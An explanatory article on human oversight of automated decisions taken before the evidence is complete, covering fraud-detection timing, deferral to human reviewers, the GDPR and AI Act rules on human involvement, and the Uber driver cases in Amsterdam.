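# Human oversight of automated decisions made before full information is available

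## What an early automated decision is and where a person can step in

In human oversight of automated decisions, people supervise systems that decide individual cases, such as whether a payment goes through, whether an applicant gets a benefit, or which patient a doctor sees first. Some of these systems use machine learning and others follow fixed rules. A supervisor typically has the authority to influence the system. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), that can mean stepping in while it runs, reversing a faulty decision, or adjusting its settings to improve later results.

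Supervising an automated system is different when the system has to decide before the facts are in. A payment platform suspends an account within an hour of the first odd transfer. An earthquake warning goes out at the first tremors. Hospital software flags a patient while the laboratory is still testing the blood sample. In each case more information is coming, and some of it will show that the system was wrong. A supervisor who reviews the case in the first hour sees the same limited evidence the system had, while one who reviews it the next day sees more, but only after the decision has had some of its effects.

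### Early decisions and merely uncertain ones

An early decision is one made while relevant information is still arriving. *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research* (Bondu, Achenchabe and colleagues, 2022) splits the process into observing pieces of information over time, choosing when to decide, and making the decision. Its example is a physician who must diagnose a patient, and perhaps send them to urgent surgery, before all the test results are back. She can act now or wait for another result, but waiting also has consequences.

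Many decisions are uncertain even when made with full information. For example, two fraud investigators can read the same complete file and disagree about it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists such disagreement as a possible cause of aleatoric uncertainty, which more evidence does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge and shrinks as those gaps are filled. Waiting therefore helps only with epistemic uncertainty, and only if useful information will arrive. Otherwise, the platform delays its decision without any benefit.

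The evidence about a case and the truth about it can also arrive at different times. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes between truth that arrives immediately, after a finite delay, or never. Card fraud mostly involves a finite delay, because the bank learns what happened days or weeks later, when customers report charges they did not make. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between the decision and the truth the "blind period", and notes that in medicine it can last months or years. With loans, the truth may never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that lending outcomes are known only for accepted applicants, so the system's own refusals prevent the lender from learning the rest. A refusal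 can still be an early decision if the lender made it while waiting for evidence, such as a payslip sent by post.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

A model can detect card fraud better when it also uses the purchases made after a suspicious payment. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) tested this on some 30 million real transactions from early 2017. In one comparison, every model used five transactions. The baseline used the suspicious payment and the four before it, while another model used the suspicious payment, the two before it and the two after. The baseline scored 0.336 and the other model 0.381 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a model ranks frauds above genuine payments.

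A first payment in a foreign country looks like theft until further payments in the same area suggest a holiday. The gain from including later payments was limited. A model given one earlier payment and three later ones scored 0.370, probably because each later payment had replaced an earlier one in the model's input window.

Waiting for more evidence also gives thieves time to commit more fraud. They use a stolen card fast, often making several payments in quick succession. In the same data, the next two transactions followed within a day of the first fraud for about 78% of the compromised cards. The extra evidence therefore arrives quickly, but some of those transactions are also fraudulent. The bank had blocked only about 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day.

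Delay cost is the harm or loss that builds up while no decision is taken. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, give the example of a cyber-attack, where slow detection leaves hackers time to exploit a flaw they have found. They note that delay cost need not rise steadily and may grow exponentially in some maintenance work. It can also depend on facts that are still unknown. Internal bleeding and gastroenteritis can look alike at first, as Bondu and colleagues observe, but an hour's delay does far more harm when the patient has internal bleeding. The doctor therefore learns the delay cost only when she has the diagnosis.

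Some early decisions can be reversed. A provisional decision takes effect now but is due to be confirmed or reversed later. For example, a self-driving car brakes when it detects a possible obstacle, then releases the brake when the obstacle turns out to be a dark spot on the road. Reversing a decision usually leaves some harm or loss, called the reversal cost. Bondu and colleagues attribute this cost to work done under the old decision that can't be reused under the new one. For a shop whose account a platform wrongly suspended, it would include the sales lost during the suspension. Weighing these costs to find the best time to decide is part of the case for waiting.

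### A payment platform with 10,000 accounts

Suppose a payment platform has 10,000 accounts, 200 of which are fraudulent. An automated check runs in the first hour and flags 200 accounts for suspension. Of those, 140 are fraudulent and 60 are legitimate.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 140 | 60 (false alarms) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 (misses) | 9,740 | 9,800 |
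| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A false alarm is a case the system acts on although nothing was wrong, and a miss is a case it should have acted on but did not. If the platform suspends every flagged account immediately, 30% of its suspensions will be wrong, and 60 frauds will continue. These errors barely show in overall accuracy. The check classifies 98.8% of accounts correctly, but a check that never flagged anyone would still be correct for about 98%.

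There are 60 errors of each kind here, but the two kinds need not be equally bad. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), contrasts a bank that annoys a customer by flagging a legitimate payment with a hospital that fails to detect a breast cancer.

A reviewer is a person with the power to approve, change or reverse an automated decision. Suppose a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks all 200 flagged accounts. She clears the 60 honest ones and confirms the 140 frauds, but she finds none of the 60 frauds the system missed, because she sees only flagged accounts. Her catch rate, the share of the system's wrong decisions that reviewers find and correct, is 100% among the flagged accounts but 50% across all 120 errors. More training or time would not raise the 50%.

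Fraud investigators face this problem. They can check only a limited number of alerts, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), and they learn about the other transactions only if customers report them. Some customers rarely read their statements. Prati and de Faria therefore warn that judging a system on verified cases alone can mislead. If the platform counted only the accounts its reviewer had looked at, it would see 140 frauds, all of them flagged, and conclude that the check finds all fraud, when it actually finds 70%.

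Someone has to review accounts that raised no suspicion. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds a method on random audits, which include cases the system would otherwise have approved by itself. On the platform, 60 of the 9,800 unflagged accounts are fraudulent, or about 1 in 163, so a random audit of 200 would find about one fraud. Such an audit catches little fraud, but it gives the platform a rough estimate of how much it is missing, and the estimate improves as audits accumulate. Each audit also takes an analyst away from other reviews immediately, while the evidence it yields may mature only weeks later.

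Deng proves that, without assumptions about how the outcomes still unknown relate to those already recorded, any of these records is consistent with every current automated decision being right and with every one being wrong. We know there are 60 misses here only because the example stipulates it. A real platform in its first hour would have to estimate the number from older cases and assume that fraud has not changed much since.

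### Where a person can act

A person can act before the decision takes effect, soon after it, on appeal, or over the system as a whole.

The EDPS considers the period before a decision takes effect the stage where oversight can matter most, because a person can still prevent the harm altogether. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch. An approval requirement means that a person must finish reviewing the decision before it takes effect, while a veto lets the decision take effect unless someone stops it. If the reviewer does not act on a decision to suspend an account, the account stays open under an approval requirement but is suspended under a veto.

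A reviewer need not see every case if the system can defer, which means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. In the fraud operations that Deng describes, the system may approve low-scoring cases, block high-scoring ones and send the ambiguous ones in between to an analyst. This works only if the system can tell which cases are doubtful and has a way to hand them over. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will do this as a flawed assumption about oversight, since a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built in a handover. The reviewer can also have options beyond a plain yes or no. A taxonomy in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) includes rejecting a decision and resuming the process when new information arrives or a deadline passes.

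Later review is human review after a decision has taken effect. For example, a reviewer may confirm or lift an account suspension already in force, perhaps with a day's more evidence than the system had. Baum and Laux classify human involvement by whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, and they treat periodic review after that point as shaping future decisions rather than the one already made. A suspension doesn't fit neatly into that scheme because it continues to affect the customer until it is lifted. Lifting it prevents further loss of access but can't undo the loss that has already occurred. When there are too many cases to review, organisations may check only a sample, so errors outside it can go unnoticed.

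An appeal differs in that the affected customer starts it. The 60 honest customers have good reason to appeal, but they need the platform to tell them what it did and why, in enough detail to challenge the decision. The 60 fraudsters the check missed will not appeal. Their victims may report them, but that is a separate and slow process.

Finally, a person can act on the system rather than on a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which watches results in aggregate and can lead to retraining or redesign. It adds compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Under systemic oversight, somebody at the platform might notice that most false alarms hit newly opened shops and change the rule that causes them, though that does little for the shops already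 suspended. Systemic oversight also includes random audits of unflagged accounts, so it is the most likely to reveal the 60 misses.

People can also control a system in advance. Baum and Laux note that a car's emergency braking is too fast for a person to correct in the moment, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. The EDPS also wants institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment.

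A person can have a place in the process and still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor needs enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A supervisor with only a few seconds to react may be unable to understand the situation well enough or, in extreme cases, to change the outcome. The law has its own test, meaningful human involvement, which is met when a person with the competence and power to change the decision really took part in it.

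### Four views

People who accept everything above can still disagree about what the platform should do in that first hour. One view is that it should wait for strong enough evidence, since later information will clear up some errors before anyone acts on them. Another is that a competent person should approve every suspension before it takes effect. A third is that the platform should suspend at once, treat the suspension as provisional, and review it soon enough to limit the damage from false alarms. A fourth is that the platform should test the check, the reviewers and the procedure together, rather than assume that the reviewer is effective.

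Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether reviewers catch errors despite automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough) and whether acting sooner leads to better results. The rest is about power and design: who controls the data a reviewer sees, who makes the final decision, and how the stages of review are arranged, including what happens to a suspended account if the reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline.

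## The case for waiting until the evidence is strong enough

People who favour waiting want the platform to choose the time of each decision as carefully as the decision itself. It would watch a suspicious account for as long as further evidence is likely to be worth more than the harm that builds up meanwhile, then decide. It would have no fixed deadline, such as an hour, and would send accounts that remain doubtful to a person.

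Researchers have developed this idea furthest in a branch of machine learning called early classification of time series. A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as an account's payments or a patient's heart rate. Classifying it means assigning it to a category, such as "fraudulent" or "honest". Bondu and colleagues treat the problem as a form of optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering information. In a classic stopping problem, someone sees a known number of values one at a time, in random order, and tries to stop at the largest, without being able to return to an earlier one. The odds in that problem follow from its rules, whereas a fraud system has to estimate them from past cases.

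### A predictor and a trigger

Most of these systems have two parts, a predictor and a trigger. The predictor uses the data so far to give each category a probability. Based on those probabilities, and sometimes the elapsed time, the trigger either commits to the most likely category or waits for the next measurement. This repeats until the trigger commits or a deadline forces an answer.

Suppose the predictor gives an account a 70% probability of fraud in the first hour, and the trigger delays the decision. After several ordinary payments, the probability falls to 8%, and the trigger classifies the account as honest. The account stays open throughout, so waiting means treating the customer as honest until then.

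Developers train both parts on complete past cases whose true category they know. They usually fit the predictor first, often with a separate version for each stage of the series (20 stages is common). Then they replay the past cases stage by stage and adjust the trigger to minimize the losses from its decisions. This requires many settled cases, which fraud teams may not have. Bondu and colleagues point out that an expert must examine each case to label it and that frauds change over time.

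The cost in question has two components:

total cost = C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t)

Here ŷ is the predicted category, y is the true category and t is the time of the decision. C_m is the cost of a wrong prediction, which can differ between misses and false alarms, and C_d is the cost of delay. The best time to decide is when the total cost is lowest, but finding that time exactly would require the complete series and the true category, so a trigger must use expected costs instead.

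Bondu and colleagues trace the delay cost to the work that follows a decision. If a repair has a deadline, one team can do the tasks in sequence after an early decision, but a late decision requires several teams working at once and extra effort to combine their work. The delay cost therefore rises steeply as the deadline approaches. For a fraudulent account, the delay cost is mostly the money stolen while the account stays open.

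### Six hours or twenty-four

The platform's first-hour check flagged 200 accounts, 30% of which were honest. Suppose that six more hours of payment data would cut the error rate to 12%, and 24 hours would cut it to 5%. An uncorrected error costs €1,000, and each hour of delay costs €20 per account.

| Time of decision | Error rate | Expected cost of error | Delay cost | Total per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
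| At once | 30% | €300 | €0 | €300 |
| After 6 hours | 12% | €120 | €120 | €240 |
| After 24 hours | 5% | €50 | €480 | €530 |

A six-hour wait is the cheapest option. It cuts the error rate by 18 percentage points for €120, while waiting another 18 hours cuts it by only 7 more points for a further €360.

Waiting six hours remains the best of these options for any delay cost between about €4 and €30 an hour, so the platform doesn't need to know that cost exactly. The assumption that nobody corrects the error matters more. If a quick review afterwards brought the average cost of an error below about €667, acting at once would be cheaper than waiting.

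The table also treats all flagged accounts alike. An account with only a 3% chance of error in the first hour has an expected error cost of €30, so spending €120 on waiting makes no sense. This is why the trigger works case by case.

### Thresholds and forecasts

The simplest trigger commits to a prediction when the predictor's highest probability passes a fixed level, say 90%. A variant called Stopping Rule combines the highest probability, its lead over the runner-up and the share of the series already seen. Another, Teaser, requires the same reliable-looking answer several times in a row.

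These rules don't estimate how much the next measurements would help. Suppose the platform's next useful evidence arrives only after 24 hours. With a 90% threshold, the platform would wait the full day on an account at 70%, at an expected cost of €530, compared with €300 for acting at once.

In *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020) proposed Economy, a method for choosing when to make a decision. At each step, it estimates the expected total cost of deciding now and of deciding at each later step. If deciding now has the lowest expected cost, it commits. Otherwise, it waits for the next measurement and recalculates.

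A related approach works backwards from the deadline. Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, writes the rule as

V_h(s) = min { g(s), λ + C_h(s) }

where s is the evidence so far, g(s) is the expected cost of error if the system stops now, and λ is the price of one more measurement. C_h(s) is the expected cost after that measurement, assuming the best choices from then on, and h is the number of measurements still available. At the deadline h is zero and the system must stop. Knowing the cost there, one can work out the best choice one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

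This calculation includes the value of being able to wait again. Suppose delay costs only €5 an hour. After six hours, 60% of the flagged accounts are fairly clear, with a 4% chance of error, and 40% are still doubtful, with a 24% chance. Waiting another 18 hours would reduce the chance of error to 6.5% for the doubtful accounts and leave it unchanged for the clear ones. Deciding every account at six hours costs an average of €150 per account, compared with €170 at 24 hours. Deciding the clear accounts at six hours and the doubtful ones at 24 lowers the average to €116. At the original €20 an hour, the extra wait would cost €360 per doubtful account and save only €175, so the platform should decide them all at six hours.

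*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which studies early warnings that a conversation or an AI agent's task is failing, proves that the best rule for raising alerts never raises one sooner when accuracy is given more weight. The proof applies to an ideal rule, though, and a trigger fitted to limited data may not always behave this way.

### How much the better triggers gain

In 2022 Bondu and colleagues rated Economy the best performer so far and credited its ability to look ahead. But the advantage over simple rules isn't reliable. Renault and colleagues compared nine published methods with three baselines (deciding at the first opportunity, waiting for the complete series, and using a plain confidence threshold) and found that the baselines often did surprisingly well.

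Newer work lets a program learn the trigger from experience. In *Alert*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the best long-run reward. They replayed each training case in stages, computed the consequences of committing and of waiting at each stage, and trained a neural network on the results. They then compared the learned trigger with existing ones on 30 public datasets.

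The main test penalized an error on the rarer category 100 times as heavily as an error on the other, and the penalty for delay grew exponentially. The best version of Alert ranked first on average for most weightings of accuracy against speed, with a statistically significant lead when delay mattered less. It tended to commit later than the other triggers but made up for the delay by avoiding heavily penalized errors. In a second test, with equal penalties for both errors and a steady penalty for delay, the researchers found no significant difference between the triggers.

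Alert also needed the right inputs. When it received only the confidence level that Economy uses, Economy beat it on almost 85% of the datasets at one weighting. Adding the raw measurements to the predictor's output didn't help Alert.

Look-ahead methods usually need refitting whenever the penalty for delay or the deadline changes. Yu's CC-AOS is a single model that covers a range of both. Yu tested it on recordings of engine noise, at six combinations of delay penalty and deadline not used in training. Its average penalty was 15.75% lower than that of models fitted separately to each combination, but it only matched fixed thresholds that Yu had tuned in advance.

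A tuned threshold is probably hard to beat because developers have already picked the level that gave the least total harm on past cases. Looking ahead seems to matter most when misses and false alarms do very different amounts of harm, or when delay does increasing damage. Those conditions are common in fraud detection and medicine, so the finding of no difference under simpler assumptions about harm shouldn't count heavily against look-ahead methods there.

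Some published test results may also be too favourable to early decisions. According to the benchmark by Renault and colleagues, 71% of the standard datasets contain series rescaled using the average and spread of the complete series. The early measurements in such a dataset therefore contain information about later ones that a live system would not have.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Waiting won't settle every case in time, so a system that waits also needs a way to defer to a person. The idea of deferral goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 study of when a character-recognition system should decline to answer. Under what researchers now call Chow's rule, the machine hands over cases when its confidence is low.

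A fuller rule also counts the cost of review and the reviewer's own mistakes. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, hand a case over when

r × c_err > c_h + (1 − a) × c_rev

On the left, r is the chance that the machine is wrong and c_err is the cost of its error. On the right, c_h is the cost of the review, a is the reviewer's accuracy and c_rev is the expected cost of an error by the reviewer.

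Suppose a review on the platform costs €40 and the reviewer, who can telephone the shop, is right 95% of the time. An error still costs €1,000, so sending her a case costs €40 plus an expected €50 for her errors, or €90 in total. Sending her a case is cheaper whenever the machine's chance of error is above 9%. At the six-hour mark, that chance is 4% for the clear accounts and 24% for the doubtful ones, so only the doubtful ones go to the reviewer. This lowers the average cost per account, including the cost of delay, from €240 to €180.

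If she doesn't have time for all the doubtful cases, she should take those with the largest expected saving, which need not be the ones the machine is least sure about:

| Account | Chance of machine error | Cost of an error | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small shop | 45% | €100 | €45 | €45 | €0 |
| Medium shop | 40% | €1,000 | €400 | €90 | €310 |
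| Large shop | 15% | €5,000 | €750 | €290 | €460 |

If she has time for only one review, she should review the large shop, even though the machine's confidence is highest for that shop. The small shop isn't worth reviewing even if she has time. Yu and colleagues prove that if reviewers follow this order, each additional review saves no more than the one before.

Researchers tested deferral to an expert on the Columbia River in the American Northwest, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A machine predicted from weather and river flow whether each day would be too warm. The researchers set a penalty of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, a day predicted safe should go to review when the chance of error exceeds 1%, and a day predicted warm only when it exceeds 33%.

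On 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, Chow's rule had an average loss of 0.416 a day and sent 31% of days to review. A more elaborate method, which estimated the machine's chance of error from six kinds of signal, had an average loss of 0.567 a day and sent 44% to review. The elaborate method ranked the machine's errors slightly better, but this didn't reduce its losses because the 1% cut-off requires very accurate estimates of small risks.

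Large savings were also possible without a reviewer. Leaving every decision to the machine, with the usual 50% cut-off, cost about 2.6 a day. Adjusting the cut-off to the costs of misses and false alarms reduced that to 0.596. Review under Chow's rule reduced it further, but most of the improvement came from taking the costs into account.

### When costs, frauds and reviewers change

A trigger fitted to last year's conditions may be wrong this year. In *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes*, Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when costs change after training. They used artificial data, kept the predictor fixed and, for most methods, let the trigger learn from the cost of each new decision. In one test, the weight on accuracy dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.4. In another, it declined gradually from 1 to 0.1 and then recovered.

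Most methods adapted to changing costs, but a threshold chosen from the entire record of past costs did not. The same threshold method adapted much better when it gave recent cases more weight. Economy did especially well because it takes the current costs as an input, though somebody has to supply them. When the costs of some categories varied at random from case to case, Alert and a modified version of Calimera, another look-ahead method, did better than Economy.

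Calimera's updates require the rest of the series after the decision, which the platform often won't have. Once the platform suspends an account, the payments that might have shown the customer to be honest never happen. Alert is easier to use in such cases because it can learn from the data up to the decision.

The evidence can also change. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (Renault and Cornuéjols, 2026) reports an experiment, again on artificial data, in which the telltale pattern moved abruptly from the first quarter of each series to the last. Thieves who learned to behave well at first would cause a similar shift. Retraining the predictor but not the trigger gave a cumulative cost of about 31, with wide variation between runs. Retraining both reduced it to 23, and a system that learned prediction and timing together reached 19. But when the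 researchers repeatedly reshuffled the categories, the joint system drifted towards deciding too early, and its cumulative cost was about 33, against 26 for the best rival.

Reviewers' accuracy can change over the course of a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper's system uses the time and the reviewer's recent record to send her fewer cases when her accuracy is likely to be low.

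The researchers tested the new system on everyday images, chest X-rays and abusive posts, mostly with simulated reviewers. For the everyday images, the simulations were based on the accuracy of three real annotators. A system that ignored time got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the images right for the three annotators, while the new system got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the third annotator's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points.

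Such a system can reduce oversight when its estimates are wrong. Mou and colleagues warn that the system takes over more cases when the reviewer appears unreliable, even if the system is the one making errors. It also estimates her accuracy only from the cases it sends her, so if it rarely defers to her, it may not detect that her accuracy has recovered.

Occasional experiments can fill that gap. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers reviewers whose availability and accuracy change. The system gets feedback only on the option it chose, so it sometimes has to choose at random to learn about the others. Under certain assumptions, the researchers prove that the average performance gap between the system and the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, although halving the guaranteed gap can take eight times as many cases. In a test on 100,000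 news articles with three simulated experts, a variant of the system mostly sent articles to experts who classified them correctly.

The random choices are a serious drawback when the decisions affect people. Under the schedule in the general proof, the system still has a 10% chance of choosing at random on the thousandth case. That is acceptable for a news archive, but a platform would have trouble explaining to a shopkeeper that it suspended her account as an experiment.

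### What the calculation leaves open

Renault and colleagues note that developers must get the numerical penalties for errors and delay from experts, and that these figures are often very uncertain. The river study's penalties of 100, 3 and 1 were illustrative, and its conclusions depended on them. When the penalty for a miss was only 5, the elaborate deferral method had a slightly higher total penalty than leaving everything to the machine. When it was 10, the method's total was 19% lower.

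Many plausible figures may lead to the same choice, as with the six-hour wait. But people can also disagree about whose losses should count. The platform's €20 an hour is an average over the flagged accounts. If all of it is stolen money, the delay costs about €29 an hour for each of the fraudulent 70% and nothing for the rest. Victims bear that cost, while honest shopkeepers bear the cost of a wrongful suspension. No formula can determine how to weigh one group's losses against the other's. Some methods avoid setting a single price and instead produce a range of triggers, some faster and others more accurate, but people still have to choose among them.

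Another weakness is the reliance on the machine's stated confidence. If the machine reports a 4% chance of error when the true chance is 24%, the platform decides a case that should have gone to a reviewer. When Yu and colleagues tested a deliberately overconfident predictor, Chow's rule produced a loss of 1.478 a day, compared with 0.566 for the method with a separate estimate of error. Across 12 ordinary predictors, correcting the stated probabilities against known outcomes worked about as well as the separate estimate, so a platform can fix much of this problem if it has enough settled cases from similar conditions.

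Conditions may not stay similar. At ten other monitoring stations, the river system's error rate rose to between 34% and 83%. Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review and was never the cheapest option. At eight of the stations, reviewing every day was cheapest, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time.

Deferral also requires a reviewer who does better than the machine on the cases she receives, which is a stricter test than doing better on average. In the river study, the machine was right on about 93% of the days that the elaborate method sent to review. The figure was high because a miss was serious enough to justify checking many correct predictions. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on easy and hard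 cases, whereas real ones may do worst on the doubtful cases that deferral sends them.

In the first hour, the platform's reviewer may have only the machine's evidence. If she too is right only 70% of the time, a review costs €40 plus an expected €300 for her errors, compared with €300 for letting the machine act alone. If she can phone the shop and reach 95% accuracy immediately, reviewing every flagged account costs €90 each and is better than waiting for any length of time. The benefit comes from the phone call, which gives her evidence the machine lacks. Queueing reduces that benefit. At €20 an hour, a three-hour wait for a reviewer adds €60 to each case, and deferring to her then saves money only if the machine's chance of error is above 15%.

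## The case for human approval before a decision takes effect

A platform that waits for good evidence may still suspend an honest shop without anyone reviewing the case. Supporters of prior approval would prevent this by keeping the account open until a competent person agrees to suspend it. The automated check could still flag the account, gather the evidence and recommend a suspension.

The harm from a wrongful suspension starts when the suspension does, and lifting it later doesn't bring back the lost sales.

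An appeal may not help much either, because customers have to know they can make one. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites an April 2026 survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. People who do know may lack the money or the details to argue their case, especially if the suspension has cut off their income. Prior approval protects customers whether or not they complain.

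Supporters also want somebody to answer for the decision. A customer or a court can ask an employee why she approved a suspension, but if nobody approved it, the company can only explain how its software works. However, the EDPS warns against adding a person merely to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The argument holds only if the approver had a real choice, and the company has to remain responsible for the conditions she works in.

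All of this concerns wrongful suspensions. Prior approval does nothing about the 60 frauds that the platform's check missed.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes close to requiring prior human approval for some decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as a prohibition in principle, under which an organisation may not make such decisions unless an exception applies.

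An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law could authorise.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to justify an automated decision must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Gellert and colleagues give the example of a bank whose computer decides on mortgages, where applicants must be able to ask an employee to reconsider. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

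The platform can therefore suspend accounts lawfully in two ways. It can have a person decide, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can automate suspensions under one of the exceptions and offer human review afterwards. To use the contract exception, it would have to show that suspending accounts without a person is necessary, not just cheaper.

The second route may become easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a company make a decision by automated means alone even when a person could have made it.

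### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring and managing workers, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

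These are mostly powers to intervene, and they don't require a person to approve each decision. A system could act by itself while a trained person watches, ready to stop it.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is the exception. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where such matches matter most, EU or national lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate.

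None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 may not apply to the payment platform. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Software that evaluates and suspends drivers is more likely to count as high-risk, because the Act also lists systems used to manage workers.

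### When human involvement is meaningful

A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee just clicks "approve" on every case. The GDPR doesn't specify what more the employee has to do, so regulators have tried to define it.

The most specific account of what a reviewer should do is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It follows a 2025 change of law that made automated decisions easier to justify in the UK. Under the guidance, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority and discretion to change the result. She has to do this for every person affected, so spot checks don't qualify, and neither does designing the system or entering its data.

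The reviewer must also do this before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it. In the ICO's examples, a manager who reviews attendance records and then issues a warning is meaningfully involved. A bank that sets credit limits automatically, and has someone look at a case only if the customer objects, has made a solely automated decision. On this test, the platform's suspension would still be solely automated even if someone reviewed it thoroughly and well the next morning. The law treats such a review separately, as a safeguard for the customer.

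The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the UK text on 29 May 2026 and appears not to have published a final version since.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, argues that a human reviewer is useful partly because she can consider things the algorithm can't. An algorithm may treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. It may also flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. The regulator thinks a decision could still count as solely automated if the reviewer can't consider anything beyond the algorithm's data.

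The platform's reviewer got the extra evidence by phoning the shop. The call also makes her involvement easier to defend legally. But it makes demands on the shopkeeper too, and the Dutch document notes that people can find requests for more information burdensome.

Formal authority can also be worthless in practice. In one of the Dutch examples, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct the system. The EDPS describes a worse case from 2020, when England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

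Reviewers who have the power to overrule a machine may hesitate to use it, for fear that the machine will turn out to be right. The Dutch regulator therefore advises organisations not to punish reviewers for overruling the machine. The regulator sets no minimum time per case but warns that daily targets can leave reviewers too little time.

The EDPS sets a higher standard, though it offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful if the person's involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The UK criteria mostly describe what the reviewer must know, do and be able to change, so she could seem to meet all of them and still approve the platform's 60 false alarms.

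### Uber and the Amsterdam courts

Uber drivers have tested these rules in court. According to Uber, its fraud process began with software that looked for suspicious patterns, and employees on a risk team made the final decision to remove a driver. The software's signal could also lead to a temporary block while the fraud case was open.

In February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to restore six drivers' accounts within a week. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) explains that the court accepted that Uber had dismissed the drivers by solely automated decisions. But this first ruling settled little, because Uber hadn't appeared in court and lost by default. According to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*, Uber complained that the judgment was "automatic and not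 considered".

In March 2021 the same court reached the opposite conclusion about four other drivers. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary, records that two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company removed a driver, so the court found that the removals weren't solely automated. Gellert and colleagues point out that under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it. The drivers hadn't contested Uber's account of its process, so the court didn't need to establish what the two employees actually did.

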